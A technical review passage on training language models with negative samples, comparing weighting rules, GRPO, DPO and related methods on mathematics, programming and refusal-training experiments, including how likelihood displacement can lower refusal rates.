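In the example of eight answers, wd1 gives each correct answer a weight of +0.18 and each wrong one −0.06, the same three-to-one ratio as the group-mean rule. With only two reward values, any rule that gives equally rewarded answers equal weights and makes the weights sum to zero must produce this ratio, so the two rules differ here only in the size of the update. With more than two reward values, they can produce different ratios. In practice, Tang and colleagues normalise over all the groups in a batch, so the weights sum to zero across the batch but not necessarily within each group.

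They trained LLaDA, an open diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on four tasks. The table compares wd1 with a version that keeps only the positive exponential weights. The Sudoku results for both are from after at most 5,000 steps.

| Task | Before training | Positive weights only | Both sets of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku (4 × 4) | 6.7% | 6.7% | 25.2% |
| Countdown | 19.5% | 13.7% | 51.2% |
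| Grade-school problems | 76.7% | 65.7% | 80.8% |
| MATH-500 | 32.4% | 29.4% | 34.4% |

Training with positive weights alone made the model worse on three tasks. This is not evidence against imitating good answers, because positive weights also train the model to imitate bad ones. In the example of eight answers, the six wrong answers would receive slightly more than half the total weight.

Tang and colleagues also varied the balance between positive and negative weights on Sudoku. Accuracy was 25.6% with equal shares, 14.1% when positive weights made up 60% of the mixture and 11.8% when they made up 40%. They argue that too much positive weight makes the model imitate answers from groups in which every answer is bad, and that too much negative weight makes it unlearn answers from groups in which every answer is good.

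wd1 gives equal total weight to its positive and negative terms, which puts it on the boundary of collapse in the theorem of Arnal and colleagues. Drawing new samples every 12 gradient steps probably helped it avoid collapse, because the policy had little time to drift between draws. A longer run of 12,500 steps raised Sudoku accuracy to 76.4%, so balanced weights did not prevent sustained improvement on that task.

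Liu and colleagues point out that the losses from correct and wrong answers can be unbalanced even when their weights cancel. Each response adds its weight times its negative log-likelihood to the loss, so if wrong answers have become much less likely than correct ones, their part of the loss is larger in magnitude. They see this as a cause of instability when the samples come from an older model.

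### Choosing the coefficient

The right amount of imitation depends on how many good and bad samples there are. Reinforcement Distillation uses pairs, so with α = 0.8 the total weight is positive if the two solutions have similar lengths. If the two correct answers in the group of eight each had weight +1 and the six wrong ones −0.8, the total would be −2.8. The penalty on each wrong answer would have to be below one third for the total to be positive. Weighted-REINFORCE, which *AGPO* (2026) writes with a weight of +λ for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones, instead penalises each incorrect answer more than it rewards each correct one when λ is below 1.

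The effect of a uniform baseline shift also depends on how hard the question is. With rewards of 1 and 0 and the group mean as baseline, a wrong answer's weight is minus the solve rate. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 therefore trains the model to imitate wrong answers on every question it solves less than 10% of the time. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, each gets a weight of +0.1. Adding imitation only to correct answers avoids this, as does skipping groups with no correct answers. With rewards of +1 and −1, the shift must be 0.2 to have the same relative effect.

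*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) tested the lowered baseline at a setting of 0.5. The method averaged 48.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. It scored 9 points higher than GRPO on MATH-500 but 1 to 5 points lower on three sets of competition problems. Too much imitation of failures on hard questions could produce this pattern, though the competition sets are small and the comparison does not isolate the cause.

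The value of the loss doesn't help in choosing the imitation coefficient, because it can keep falling in both good and bad runs. Xu and colleagues instead tracked accuracy, the size of the updates and the log-likelihoods of correct and incorrect solutions. With too little imitation, both log-likelihoods dropped suddenly, accuracy fell and, in some runs, the updates became much larger. A slow decline in both log-likelihoods was harmless while accuracy rose. With too much imitation, as at α = 0.2, training was stable but accuracy stayed near its starting level.

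## Whether negative samples help on reasoning tasks

The remedies described so far make it safer to train on wrong answers, but they are only useful if the model learns something from those answers. Mathematics and programming are good tests of this because a program can check every answer. Researchers can then train models on all the answers, only the correct ones, or only the wrong ones, and compare the results.

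### Wrong answers in a fixed dataset

Le Roux and colleagues made this comparison off-policy with their tapered algorithm, which gradually removes the penalty on wrong answers as they become unlikely. They had Llama 3 8B generate 16 solutions to each of the 7,473 GSM8K training questions and 32 to each of the 7,500 MATH training problems. They then trained one model on all the solutions and another on only the correct ones.

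Training only on correct solutions was stable, but it led to substantially lower accuracy on GSM8K than training on all the solutions. The result was similar on MATH, where training on all the solutions nearly doubled the starting model's accuracy. Most of the advantage of using all the solutions on GSM8K came from questions that the model had rarely or never solved. However, about a third of the GSM8K solutions were wrong and training made one pass through the data, so the model trained only on correct ones probably also received about a third fewer updates.

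They then varied the balance between correct and wrong answers. With rewards of +1 and −1 and a baseline V, a correct answer has a weight of 1 − V and a wrong one has a weight of −(1 + V). If a share s of the answers is correct, the effective share of positives is

s(1 − V) / [s(1 − V) + (1 − s)(1 + V)]

If half the samples in a dataset are correct, V = 0.7 gives each correct sample a weight of +0.3 and each incorrect one a weight of −1.7, so the effective share of correct samples is 15%. Setting V to the group mean always makes this share 50%, because the positive and negative weights then sum to zero.

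Le Roux and colleagues built two GSM8K datasets of 50,000 solutions each, one with 10% correct solutions and the other with 50%. They then used the baseline to vary the effective share of correct solutions from 1% to 100%. On both datasets, accuracy peaked at an effective share of about 10–20% and fell markedly above 50%. The best range was the same on MATH.

With the plain weighted loss, any effective share below 50% makes the total weight negative, and the policy then tends to collapse. The tapered penalty probably makes such a low share usable. It also shifts the balance towards correct answers during training, because wrong answers lose weight as they become unlikely.

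The same experiments led to a sampling scheme for repeated rounds of training. The trainer samples 64 solutions per question, keeps the first correct one for each question, and fills the rest of the 50,000-solution batch with randomly chosen wrong ones. GSM8K has 7,473 questions, so correct solutions make up at most 15% of the batch, which is within the best range. The scheme reached 79.6% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. Uniform sampling also includes wrong answers, so this comparison tests the mixture, not whether wrong answers help. The scheme worked less well in the early rounds on MATH, when the model had few correct solutions to learn from.

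Le Roux and colleagues suggest that a low share of positive examples helps partly by directing training towards hard questions. If the model solves one question 15 times out of 16 and another only once out of 16, a dataset of correct answers contains 15 examples from the first question and one from the second. A dataset of wrong answers contains one example from the first and 15 from the second.

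### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues went further by training on wrong answers alone. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba with extensive mathematical pretraining, and the MATH training problems. In each round, the model generated eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, and they updated it four times before collecting new answers. One run used only correct answers, weighted +1, and another used only wrong answers, weighted −1. They didn't subtract a baseline in either run, because the rewards within each run were identical and subtracting their mean would have made every weight zero.

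They then sampled 256 answers to each test problem to estimate pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 shows how many problems the model can still solve in 256 tries, and it falls if the model's answers become less varied.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@16 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
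|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 91.6% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 86.2% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 92.4% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 90.6% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6% | 92.4% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Penalising wrong answers without reinforcing correct ones raised accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, almost as much as GRPO did. Training on correct answers alone also raised accuracy, but the model did worse than before training when given four or more attempts per problem. The MATH results are more reliable than those on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, so the difference between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.

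Weighted-REINFORCE is a compromise that gives each correct answer a weight of +0.1 and each wrong one −1. It matched the best pass@1 score on MATH and kept almost all of the starting model's pass@256.

Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, which can answer directly or after long reasoning, in its direct mode. Penalizing only wrong answers brought its accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to GRPO's 93.9% and to the 94.5% that the model achieved in its reasoning mode before this training. Training only on correct answers brought no improvement. The penalties may therefore have mainly brought out an ability the model already had.

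### Why on-policy penalties do not run away

These results are consistent with the argument that negative weights leave the loss without a lower bound, because that argument is about the weighted log-likelihood on a fixed dataset. Here the samples are on-policy, so the average push on the logit of a token with probability p is p(1 − p), which approaches zero as the token becomes unlikely.

In their analysis, Zhu and colleagues write the loss with the probability p of each token instead of its logarithm, which directly gives a push of p(1 − p). Their code uses the clipped importance ratio, which gives a freshly sampled token a push of 1 − p. The model samples that token with probability p, so the average push is also p(1 − p).

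Performance still declined noticeably after hundreds of updates on wrong answers alone, but Weighted-REINFORCE avoided this decline. Long runs may therefore need some reinforcement of correct answers, even when the objective is bounded.

### Why correct answers alone reduce variety

Reinforcing correct answers and penalising wrong ones give the same update on average when the samples come from the model π. This is because Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) is zero, so the part from correct answers is exactly minus the part from wrong ones. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to compare weighting rules.

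Suppose a model gives two correct answers, A and C, with probability 0.3 each and a wrong answer, B, with probability 0.4. The table shows how a step of size 1 changes the logits.

| Update | A (correct) | C (correct) | B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives A, and the trainer reinforces it | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| The model gives C, and the trainer reinforces it | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| The model gives B, and the trainer penalises it | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.6 |
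| Average when reinforcing correct answers only | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Average when penalising wrong answers only | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.24 |

Reinforcing correct answers and penalising wrong ones give the same update on average, but individual steps differ. Reinforcing the correct answer A lowers the probability of the other correct answer, C, whereas penalising the wrong answer B raises both. With few samples per question, reinforcement makes one correct answer likelier than the other by chance, and later steps widen the gap because the average update favours whichever correct answer is already likelier. Penalties create much less of this chance imbalance.

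The identity holds only with unlimited fresh samples. Any difference between the two kinds of training must therefore come from small samples, reused answers or details of the optimiser, and these vary between experiments.

### Results on other base models

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on three models with a different set of mathematics problems. Each run lasted 300 rounds, with 16 updates per round instead of the four that Zhu and colleagues used. The baseline was DAPO, a refined version of GRPO that learns from both correct and incorrect answers.

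Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only correct answers or only wrong answers raised the training reward, but by less than training on both. Training on only wrong answers matched DAPO at pass@32. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason from a stronger model's answers, got worse when trained on either kind alone and improved steadily only when trained on both.

Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model without further training, failed when trained on only correct or only wrong answers. With only correct answers, it learned to guess the final answer without working through the problem. With only wrong answers, its reward fluctuated without lasting improvement, and it sometimes produced garbled text. The penalties kept moving probability away from likely tokens, and nothing in the training directed that probability towards sensible ones.

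Tang and colleagues also counted how many short token sequences in the models' new answers had appeared in earlier correct answers and how many had never appeared before. Models trained on correct answers repeated the most sequences from earlier correct answers, models trained on wrong answers produced the most new sequences, and models trained with DAPO were in between. New sequences can be useless, however, as the garbled text shows.

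Among the relative weightings tested on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, validation results were best when positive advantages counted half as much as negative ones. Multiplying both by the same factor mattered much less than changing their ratio.

### Penalising only part of a wrong answer

Penalising a whole wrong answer also penalises any steps it shares with correct answers. *ResRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Weighted-REINFORCE makes this side effect worse because it emphasises penalties. The paper traces the problem to the model's last layer, which turns an internal representation of the text so far into logits. In this layer, the overlap between two tokens' gradients equals the overlap between their prediction errors multiplied by the overlap between their internal representations. Penalising a token in a wrong answer can therefore strongly affect a token in a correct answer if the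 model represents their contexts similarly.

Their method, ResRL, reduces the penalty where such overlap is likely:

1. For each question, collect the internal representations of tokens from the correct answers and subtract their average.
2. Find the few directions in which these representations vary most.
3. For each token in a wrong answer, measure how much of its representation lies outside those directions.
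4. Apply the full penalty to the tokens with the largest remainders and a reduced penalty to those with the smallest.

Tang and colleagues select tokens by probability instead. Strengthening the penalty on high-probability tokens raised entropy, while strengthening it on low-probability tokens lowered entropy. This agrees with the squeezing effect, in which a penalty on an unlikely option mostly raises the probability of the model's top choice. Their method, A3PO, initially doubles the weight of the most likely fifth of tokens in wrong answers and the least likely fifth in correct answers. The extra weight falls to zero over 200 steps, because a lasting emphasis on negative samples widened the mismatch between the probabilities computed by the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model.

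The table gives average accuracy on each study's own benchmarks, so the rows are not comparable with one another.

| Study and model | GRPO | Weighted-REINFORCE | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.0% | 37.4% | 40.4% |
| Tang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | 42.5% | 45.3% | 48.7% |
| Tang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.9% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
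| Lin and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | 35.9% | 47.5% | 48.6% |
| Lin and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 53.1% | 52.1% | 57.0% |
| Lin and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 56.2% | 61.9% | 64.7% |

Weighted-REINFORCE beat GRPO on five of the six models, including the two that got worse when they learned from wrong answers alone. Even a small weight on correct answers seems to make a large difference. The size of Weighted-REINFORCE's lead in the experiments by Lin and colleagues is less certain, because the standard methods may have been poorly tuned. DAPO averaged only 45.8% on their Qwen3-8B, barely above the untrained model's 45.1%, although it beat GRPO on every model that Tang and colleagues tested.

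ResRL beat Weighted-REINFORCE on all three models, but it also adjusts rewards to discourage long answers, so its lower penalties on shared content may not account for the whole lead. An emphasis on penalties that works well in mathematics doesn't necessarily work as well in programming. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Weighted-REINFORCE raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B only from 30.5% to 32.8%, while GRPO reached 39.5% and ResRL 43.2%.

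A3PO strengthens the penalty on the likeliest tokens in a wrong answer, while ResRL weakens the penalty on tokens that correct answers share. These are often the same tokens, so the two methods seem to conflict. The conflict is smaller for tokens the model is nearly certain about, because the push on a token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. At p = 0.99 the push is scaled by only 0.01, so doubling the penalty changes little. A3PO's extra weight therefore mainly affects tokens that are likely but not certain.

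### Plausible wrong answers

Wrong answers also differ in quality. Some break the required format, while others contain one subtle mistake in an otherwise sound argument. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn more from the second kind.

One experiment reversed the usual reward to train a 7-billion-parameter model to produce convincing mistakes. The highest reward went to correctly formatted answers that had a wrong result but whose reasoning scored well with both a reward model and a language model acting as judge. Correct answers received little reward, and badly formatted ones received −1. The trained model's mistakes were mostly false facts or misapplied theorems, while ordinary wrong answers more often contained plain errors of logic.

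Di and colleagues used these answers as the rejected responses in DPO, with the target model's own correct answers as the preferred ones. The target models had already gone through reinforcement learning. The table gives the average of seven benchmark scores, five in mathematics and two in science. The paper reports lower averages because it divides the sum of the seven scores by eight.

| Further training after reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
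|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 36.7% | 28.0% |
| DPO with ordinary wrong answers | 44.4% | 32.3% | 27.4% |
| DPO with wrong answers from a model trained on a language-model judge's ratings | 44.2% | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| DPO with plausible wrong answers | 45.6% | 37.4% | 28.3% |
| Imitation of wrong answers | 43.3% | 36.4% | 26.8% |

Only plausible wrong answers helped all three models, and the gain was only about half a point. On Qwen2.5-7B, the entire gain came from ARC, a set of school science questions. Without ARC, the model's average would have been slightly lower than before the extra training. The evidence that plausible mistakes are better than ordinary ones is stronger than the evidence that they improve a well-trained model.

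The benefit of penalising near-correct answers is surprising, since they share the most content with correct ones and penalising them should do the most damage. DPO may avoid some of this damage because each pair also contains a correct answer, whose positive weight can offset the penalty on shared steps, so the model learns mainly from the difference between the two answers. An ordinary wrong answer may differ from the correct one in so many ways that the pair gives little information about which difference mattered.

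For the last row of the table, the trainer gave wrong answers a positive weight and fine-tuned the model to reproduce them, in the hope that it would learn from the valid steps they contain. Other researchers had reported that this improves performance outside the training domain. It raised the ARC score of two of the three models but lowered each model's average score. Such results show whether wrong answers contain something worth imitating, not whether penalizing them works.

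### Wrong answers or hard problems

Changing the balance between correct and wrong answers often also changes how much each problem counts. Decugis and colleagues separated the two effects by varying one at a time. Their smaller model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, was first trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's answers and then trained on programming problems. The table shows results on two versions of LiveCodeBench. The group-mean rule here is GRPO without division by the standard deviation.

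| Training | Effective share of positives | Version 6, pass@1 | Version 6, pass@100 | Version 5, pass@1 | Version 5, pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 15.2% | 52.2% | 21.9% | 71.2% |
| Correct answers only | 100% | 29.4% | 55.8% | 40.7% | 69.8% |
| Group mean | 50% | 37.4% | 62.5% | 52.6% | 80.6% |
| Group mean, failures doubled | 33% | 35.7% | 60.5% | 53.4% | 79.6% |
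| Group mean, emphasis on harder problems | 50% | 40.3% | 66.0% | 56.3% | 82.1% |
| FADE | 23–50% | 40.7% | 68.2% | 56.1% | 82.0% |

Training on wrong answers as well as correct ones clearly helped here. The group-mean rule, which uses both, scored 8 to 12 points higher at pass@1 and 7 to 11 points higher at pass@100 than training on correct answers alone. Giving failures twice the weight of successes gave no consistent further gain, but emphasising harder problems improved every score in the table.

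When the group mean is the baseline, the total weight on correct answers to a problem is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is now the problem's solve rate. This weight peaks at p = 0.5. If most problems are harder than that, training mainly improves the easier ones and does little for the hardest, so pass@k gains less at large k. The rule in the fifth row uses p(1 − p)², which peaks at p = 1/3. Of the rules that Decugis and colleagues tested on version 6, those that peaked between 0.25 and 0.4 gave the best pass@100.

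FADE adjusts both the emphasis on hard problems and the penalty on failures during training. For a problem with solve rate p, it makes the total weight on correct answers proportional to p(1 − p)^α and sets

α = (1 − average solve rate) / (average solve rate)

so the emphasis peaks at the current average solve rate. If the model solves a quarter of its problems, α is 3 and the peak is at 0.25. FADE also divides negative weights by

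δ = 1 + entropy − target entropy

limited to between 0.3 and 1. When entropy is 0.5 below its target, failures count double. When entropy is at or above the target, positive and negative weights balance.

On the 7-billion-parameter model, FADE beats the fixed rule that emphasises harder problems by only a small margin on version 6 and not at all on version 5. Most of FADE's improvement over the group mean therefore seems to come from emphasising harder problems. On a 32-billion-parameter model, FADE scored 63.1% on version 6 at pass@1, compared with 62.0% for the group mean, and 85.3% at pass@100, compared with 83.7%.

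Too much weight on failures can also damage a model through the optimiser. When the weights of a group sum to a negative number, the gradient pushes up the logit of every token that the model did not sample, in proportion to the token's probability. This push is tiny for very rare tokens. But Adam, a standard optimiser used in these experiments, rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent size, so the logits of rare tokens can rise as fast as those of common ones. Decugis and colleagues found that a strong bias towards failures raised entropy and could block learning, especially in smaller models. The same mechanism may explain why Qwen3-8B-Base produced garbled text when it learned only from wrong answers.

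### What explains the disagreements

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. In the table from Zhu and colleagues, the five training methods are within 2.5 points of one another on MATH at pass@1, but training on correct answers alone scores more than 4 points below every other method at pass@256. Xiong and colleagues found that discarding wrong answers lowered accuracy by less than a point compared with GRPO, but they measured only average accuracy, where the difference is smallest. The choice of measure doesn't explain all of the disagreement, since Decugis and colleagues found a large gap even at pass@1.

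Training length probably accounts for some of that remaining gap. Models that learn only from correct answers often improve quickly and then slow down as their entropy falls, so a short comparison favours them. Decugis and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model for 17,500 steps or more and compared the methods once their results had levelled off. Training only on wrong answers also stops working in long runs, so a long comparison favours a mixture of correct and wrong answers over either alone.

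The base model matters most when training uses only correct or only wrong answers. Tang and colleagues used the same procedure on all three models, yet training on wrong answers alone helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B and harmed or failed to improve the others. Penalizing an answer moves probability to the answers that were already likely, so it works best when those are good. The benefit of combining correct and wrong answers depends less on the model family. Le Roux and colleagues found it on Llama 3 8B, and Reinforcement Distillation found it on a small Qwen model that learned from a stronger model's mistakes.

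The age of the data seems to affect which loss is safe more than it affects whether wrong answers are useful. On the same fixed GSM8K solutions, plain REINFORCE collapsed, while the tapered algorithm learned more from all the solutions than from the correct ones alone. Tang and colleagues updated every model 16 times per round, so staleness doesn't explain why their models had different outcomes. But it may be part of why training on wrong answers alone worked less well for them than for Zhu and colleagues, who made only four updates per round.

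The studies disagree most about the right balance, which becomes clearer when each recommendation is expressed as an effective share of positives.

| Study | Recommended or tested balance | Effective share of positives |
|---|---|---|
| Le Roux and colleagues | best range on GSM8K and MATH | 10–20% |
| Zhu and colleagues | weights of +0.1 and −1 | about 15% at a solve rate of 63% |
| Tang and colleagues | positive advantages at half strength | 33% |
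| Decugis and colleagues | δ between 0.3 and 1 | 23–50% |
| Arnal and colleagues | group mean lowered by 0.1, rewards of +1 and −1 | 57% when two of eight answers are correct |

Arnal and colleagues needed more than 50% to keep training stable, while the other four studies used 50% or less. The loss probably explains the difference. Arnal and colleagues applied the plain weighted log-likelihood to answers up to 250 updates old, so only the positive weights counteracted the penalties. In the other four studies, clipping or tapering weakened a penalty once the model had moved away from the wrong answer, which allowed more weight on failures.

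## Whether negative samples help or harm helpfulness and safety

A program can check a mathematics answer, and a model improves when it moves probability from a wrong answer to the correct one. Helpfulness and safety have no such check. A request usually has many acceptable responses, people disagree about which is best, and the scores come from annotators or from models trained on their judgements. When training lowers the probability of one response, that probability may move to a worse one.

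### Refusal training that made models refuse less

In one set of experiments the replacements were much worse. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more:

1. Each model wrote two responses to every request in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts.
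2. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal.
3. Refusals counted as preferred. If both responses were of the same kind, a reward model chose between them.
4. The model trained with DPO on 85% of the requests, and the rest served as a test set.

On the training requests, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on the test requests were similar. Safety training often involves a tradeoff between refusals and helpfulness, but these runs used no data meant to make the models more helpful.

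For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so DPO penalised one refusal to favour another. Although the DPO loss fell, the preferred refusals became less likely and harmful responses became more likely. This is likelihood displacement, which Razin and colleagues call benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse.

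The same thing happens in a simpler experiment with a single prompt and one-word answers. Each model had to agree or disagree with a statement. It was briefly fine-tuned on the preferred word, then trained with DPO on one randomly chosen statement. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of the preferred word, before and at its lowest | Notable words that gained |
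|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99, then 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98, then 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85, then 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65, then 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |

The displacement in the first row is benign because the model still agrees with the statement. In the other rows, the two words have similar meanings, and words with a different or opposite meaning gained probability.

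### Why similar pairs backfire

DPO can make the preferred word less likely because a real model computes every word's logit from the same internal representation of the text so far. This representation is a list of numbers, which the model multiplies by a separate list for each word to get that word's logit.

Suppose each list has only one number, which measures agreement: +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the representation in the direction of the difference, −1 − (−2) = +1. A step of size 1 then changes the logits as follows:

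| Word | Number for the word | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | +1 | +1 |
| No | −1 | −1 |
| Never | −2 | −2 |

"No" has gained on "Never", which is the aim of DPO, but "Yes" has gained on both. The example leaves out the changes that training also makes to each word's own list of numbers. Razin and colleagues include both kinds of change, and prove that the words that gain most are those whose lists point most nearly in the same direction as the preferred word's list minus the rejected word's list.

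A short calculation extends this to whole responses. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the log-likelihoods of the preferred and rejected responses. DPO gives the two responses weights of equal size, c and −c. After a small step of size η, the log-likelihood of the preferred response changes by about

ηc · (‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻)

The first term is the effect of reinforcing the preferred response, and the second is the side effect of penalising the rejected one. The preferred response loses probability when the overlap g⁺·g⁻ exceeds ‖g⁺‖². This happens only if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is larger, which is more likely when the rejected response is longer or less probable. Adding an imitation term of strength λ protects the preferred response by raising the threshold to (1 + λ/c) · ‖g⁺‖².

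Computing these gradients for every pair is expensive. Razin and colleagues derived a cheaper score of the same form, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). If S⁺ and S⁻ are the sums of the model's internal representations over all positions in the two responses, the score is

S⁺·S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖²

Computing the score takes one pass through the data and no training. To test it, the researchers selected groups of 512 pairs with low, middling and high scores from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and trained a model on each group. The log-likelihood of the preferred responses fell further in groups with higher scores, and rose in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the fall, so two responses with similar text do not necessarily have similar representations in the model.

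### Choosing pairs that differ

For the refusal experiment, they adjusted the score for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Refusal rates then rose instead of falling. Training on all the pairs with an imitation term added to DPO also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell when they kept more.

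Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have the highest scores, and training on either kind of pair alone reduced refusals. A trainer who already has refusal labels might therefore get much of the benefit by dropping both kinds of pair. DPO also worked normally on human-labelled responses from a range of other models.

Whether displacement occurs in general preference training also depends on the pairs. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that preferred responses lost probability when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday instructions. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, preferred responses gained probability and rejected ones lost it. They attribute the difference to the second model's larger capacity and to UltraFeedback's more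 distinct pairs, which may contain one response from GPT-4 and one from the weaker GPT-3.5.

DPO often improves general instruction following, so displacement is probably harmless there in many cases. Refusal training is riskier because the probability displaced from one refusal may go to a harmful answer.

### When a penalty beats imitation

Tajwar and colleagues also compared penalizing bad responses with imitating good ones. They found that the penalty helps considerably when the starting model rarely gives good responses, but that imitation does about as well when the model already gives them often.

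The first test used a simulated problem with ten-token responses drawn from a vocabulary of 100. One reward function peaked at responses the starting policy rarely gave, and another peaked near its usual responses. All the methods learned from fixed data. Methods with a penalty beat the best imitation method, but by less when the rewarded responses were already common. Adding an unlikelihood-style penalty to plain imitation of the best samples closed most of the gap to IPO, a variant of DPO. In a version with one-token responses, imitation beat IPO when the rewarded responses were common.

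Language models showed the same pattern. DPO clearly beat fine-tuning on the preferred responses when the reward favoured very short responses, which the model rarely wrote, but the two did equally well when the reward favoured responses of average length. DPO also achieved higher rewards on AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback, though those scores came from reward models, not people.

The explanation depends on the difference between mode-covering and mode-seeking objectives. A mode is a response, or a group of similar responses, with high probability. A mode-covering objective penalises a model for missing any good response, while a mode-seeking one penalises it for giving bad responses but allows it to give only some of the good ones. Weighted likelihood with positive weights minimises the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence from the best policy, which is mode-covering, whereas on-policy reinforcement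 learning minimises the reverse divergence, which is mode-seeking.

Suppose the best policy gives each of two good responses with probability 0.49 and a bad one with probability 0.02. Two imperfect models then compare as follows:

| | Good response 1 | Good response 2 | Bad response | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |
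| Second model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |

The forward divergence is lower for the second model, which gives the bad response 40% of the time, because the first model almost never gives one of the good responses. The reverse divergence is lower for the first model. Both divergences are zero for the best policy, so the choice between them matters only when limited data, training or model capacity keeps the model from reaching that policy.

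Tajwar and colleagues show that squeezing gives DPO's penalty a mode-seeking effect, although DPO does not exactly minimise the reverse divergence. This effect helps only if the most likely response is a good one.

They also prove that a penalty leaves preferred responses at least as likely as imitation alone would, if the average overlap g⁺·g⁻ is zero or negative throughout training. The formula for a small step gives the same condition. When the overlap is between zero and ‖g⁺‖², the penalty slows the rise in the preferred response's probability, and when the overlap is above ‖g⁺‖², the penalty makes that probability fall.

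The refusal experiments therefore combined two unfavourable conditions. The models already refused most requests, so a penalty could improve little, and the two responses in most pairs were similar.

### Separating the two parts of DPO

Measuring response probabilities before and after DPO shows only the combined effect of reinforcement and penalty. To separate the two, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, collected the finished model's responses to a set of prompts and checked which part of the loss had been moving the model towards those responses at earlier points in training.

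Let L_end be the negative log-likelihood of the final responses, and let L_part be either the positive or the negative part of the DPO loss. The measure is

δ = ∇L_end · ∇L_part

A small step of size η on that part lowers L_end by about η · δ, so a positive δ means that the part moves the model towards its final responses. Because gradients add, the δ values for the two parts sum to the δ for the whole loss.

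They trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on UltraFeedback. On new UltraFeedback prompts, the positive part accounted for most of Pythia's movement towards its final responses, and the negative part had no clear effect in either direction. On helpfulness prompts from a different dataset, the positive part moved both models towards their final responses early in training, while the negative part moved them away. Later in training, these effects reversed.

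A part with a negative δ works against the final responses, but it could still be useful because those responses are not necessarily the best ones. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed the negative part (the penalty) early in training and, in separate runs, the positive part late in training, when each had a negative δ. Both changes lowered the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge model rated the trained model's response above that of the model before DPO. The penalty therefore helped even while it worked against the final responses. They interpret each part as restraining the other, the penalty early in training and the positive part later.

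They then shifted weight from the positive part to the negative part during training, multiplying the positive part by 2(1 − λ) and the negative part by 2λ as λ rose from 0 to 1. Setting λ to 0.5 gives ordinary DPO.

| Training | Win rate, Qwen3-1.7B | Win rate, Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 72.1% | 67.1% |
| Several schedules with rising λ | 83.6–87.9% | 69.5–77.5% |

The win rates are not corrected for length, and judge models often favour longer responses, so part of the gain may come from length.

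The schedules are also hard to reconcile with the removal experiments. The schedule selected for Qwen3-1.7B uses only the positive part for the first 100 steps and only the negative part after step 200. But removing the negative part for the first 120 steps, or the positive part from step 180, lowered the win rate. The drop from removing the negative part early may be temporary, since the experiment measured the model before the negative part could return. The schedule's gradual transition and doubled weights may also help explain the discrepancy.

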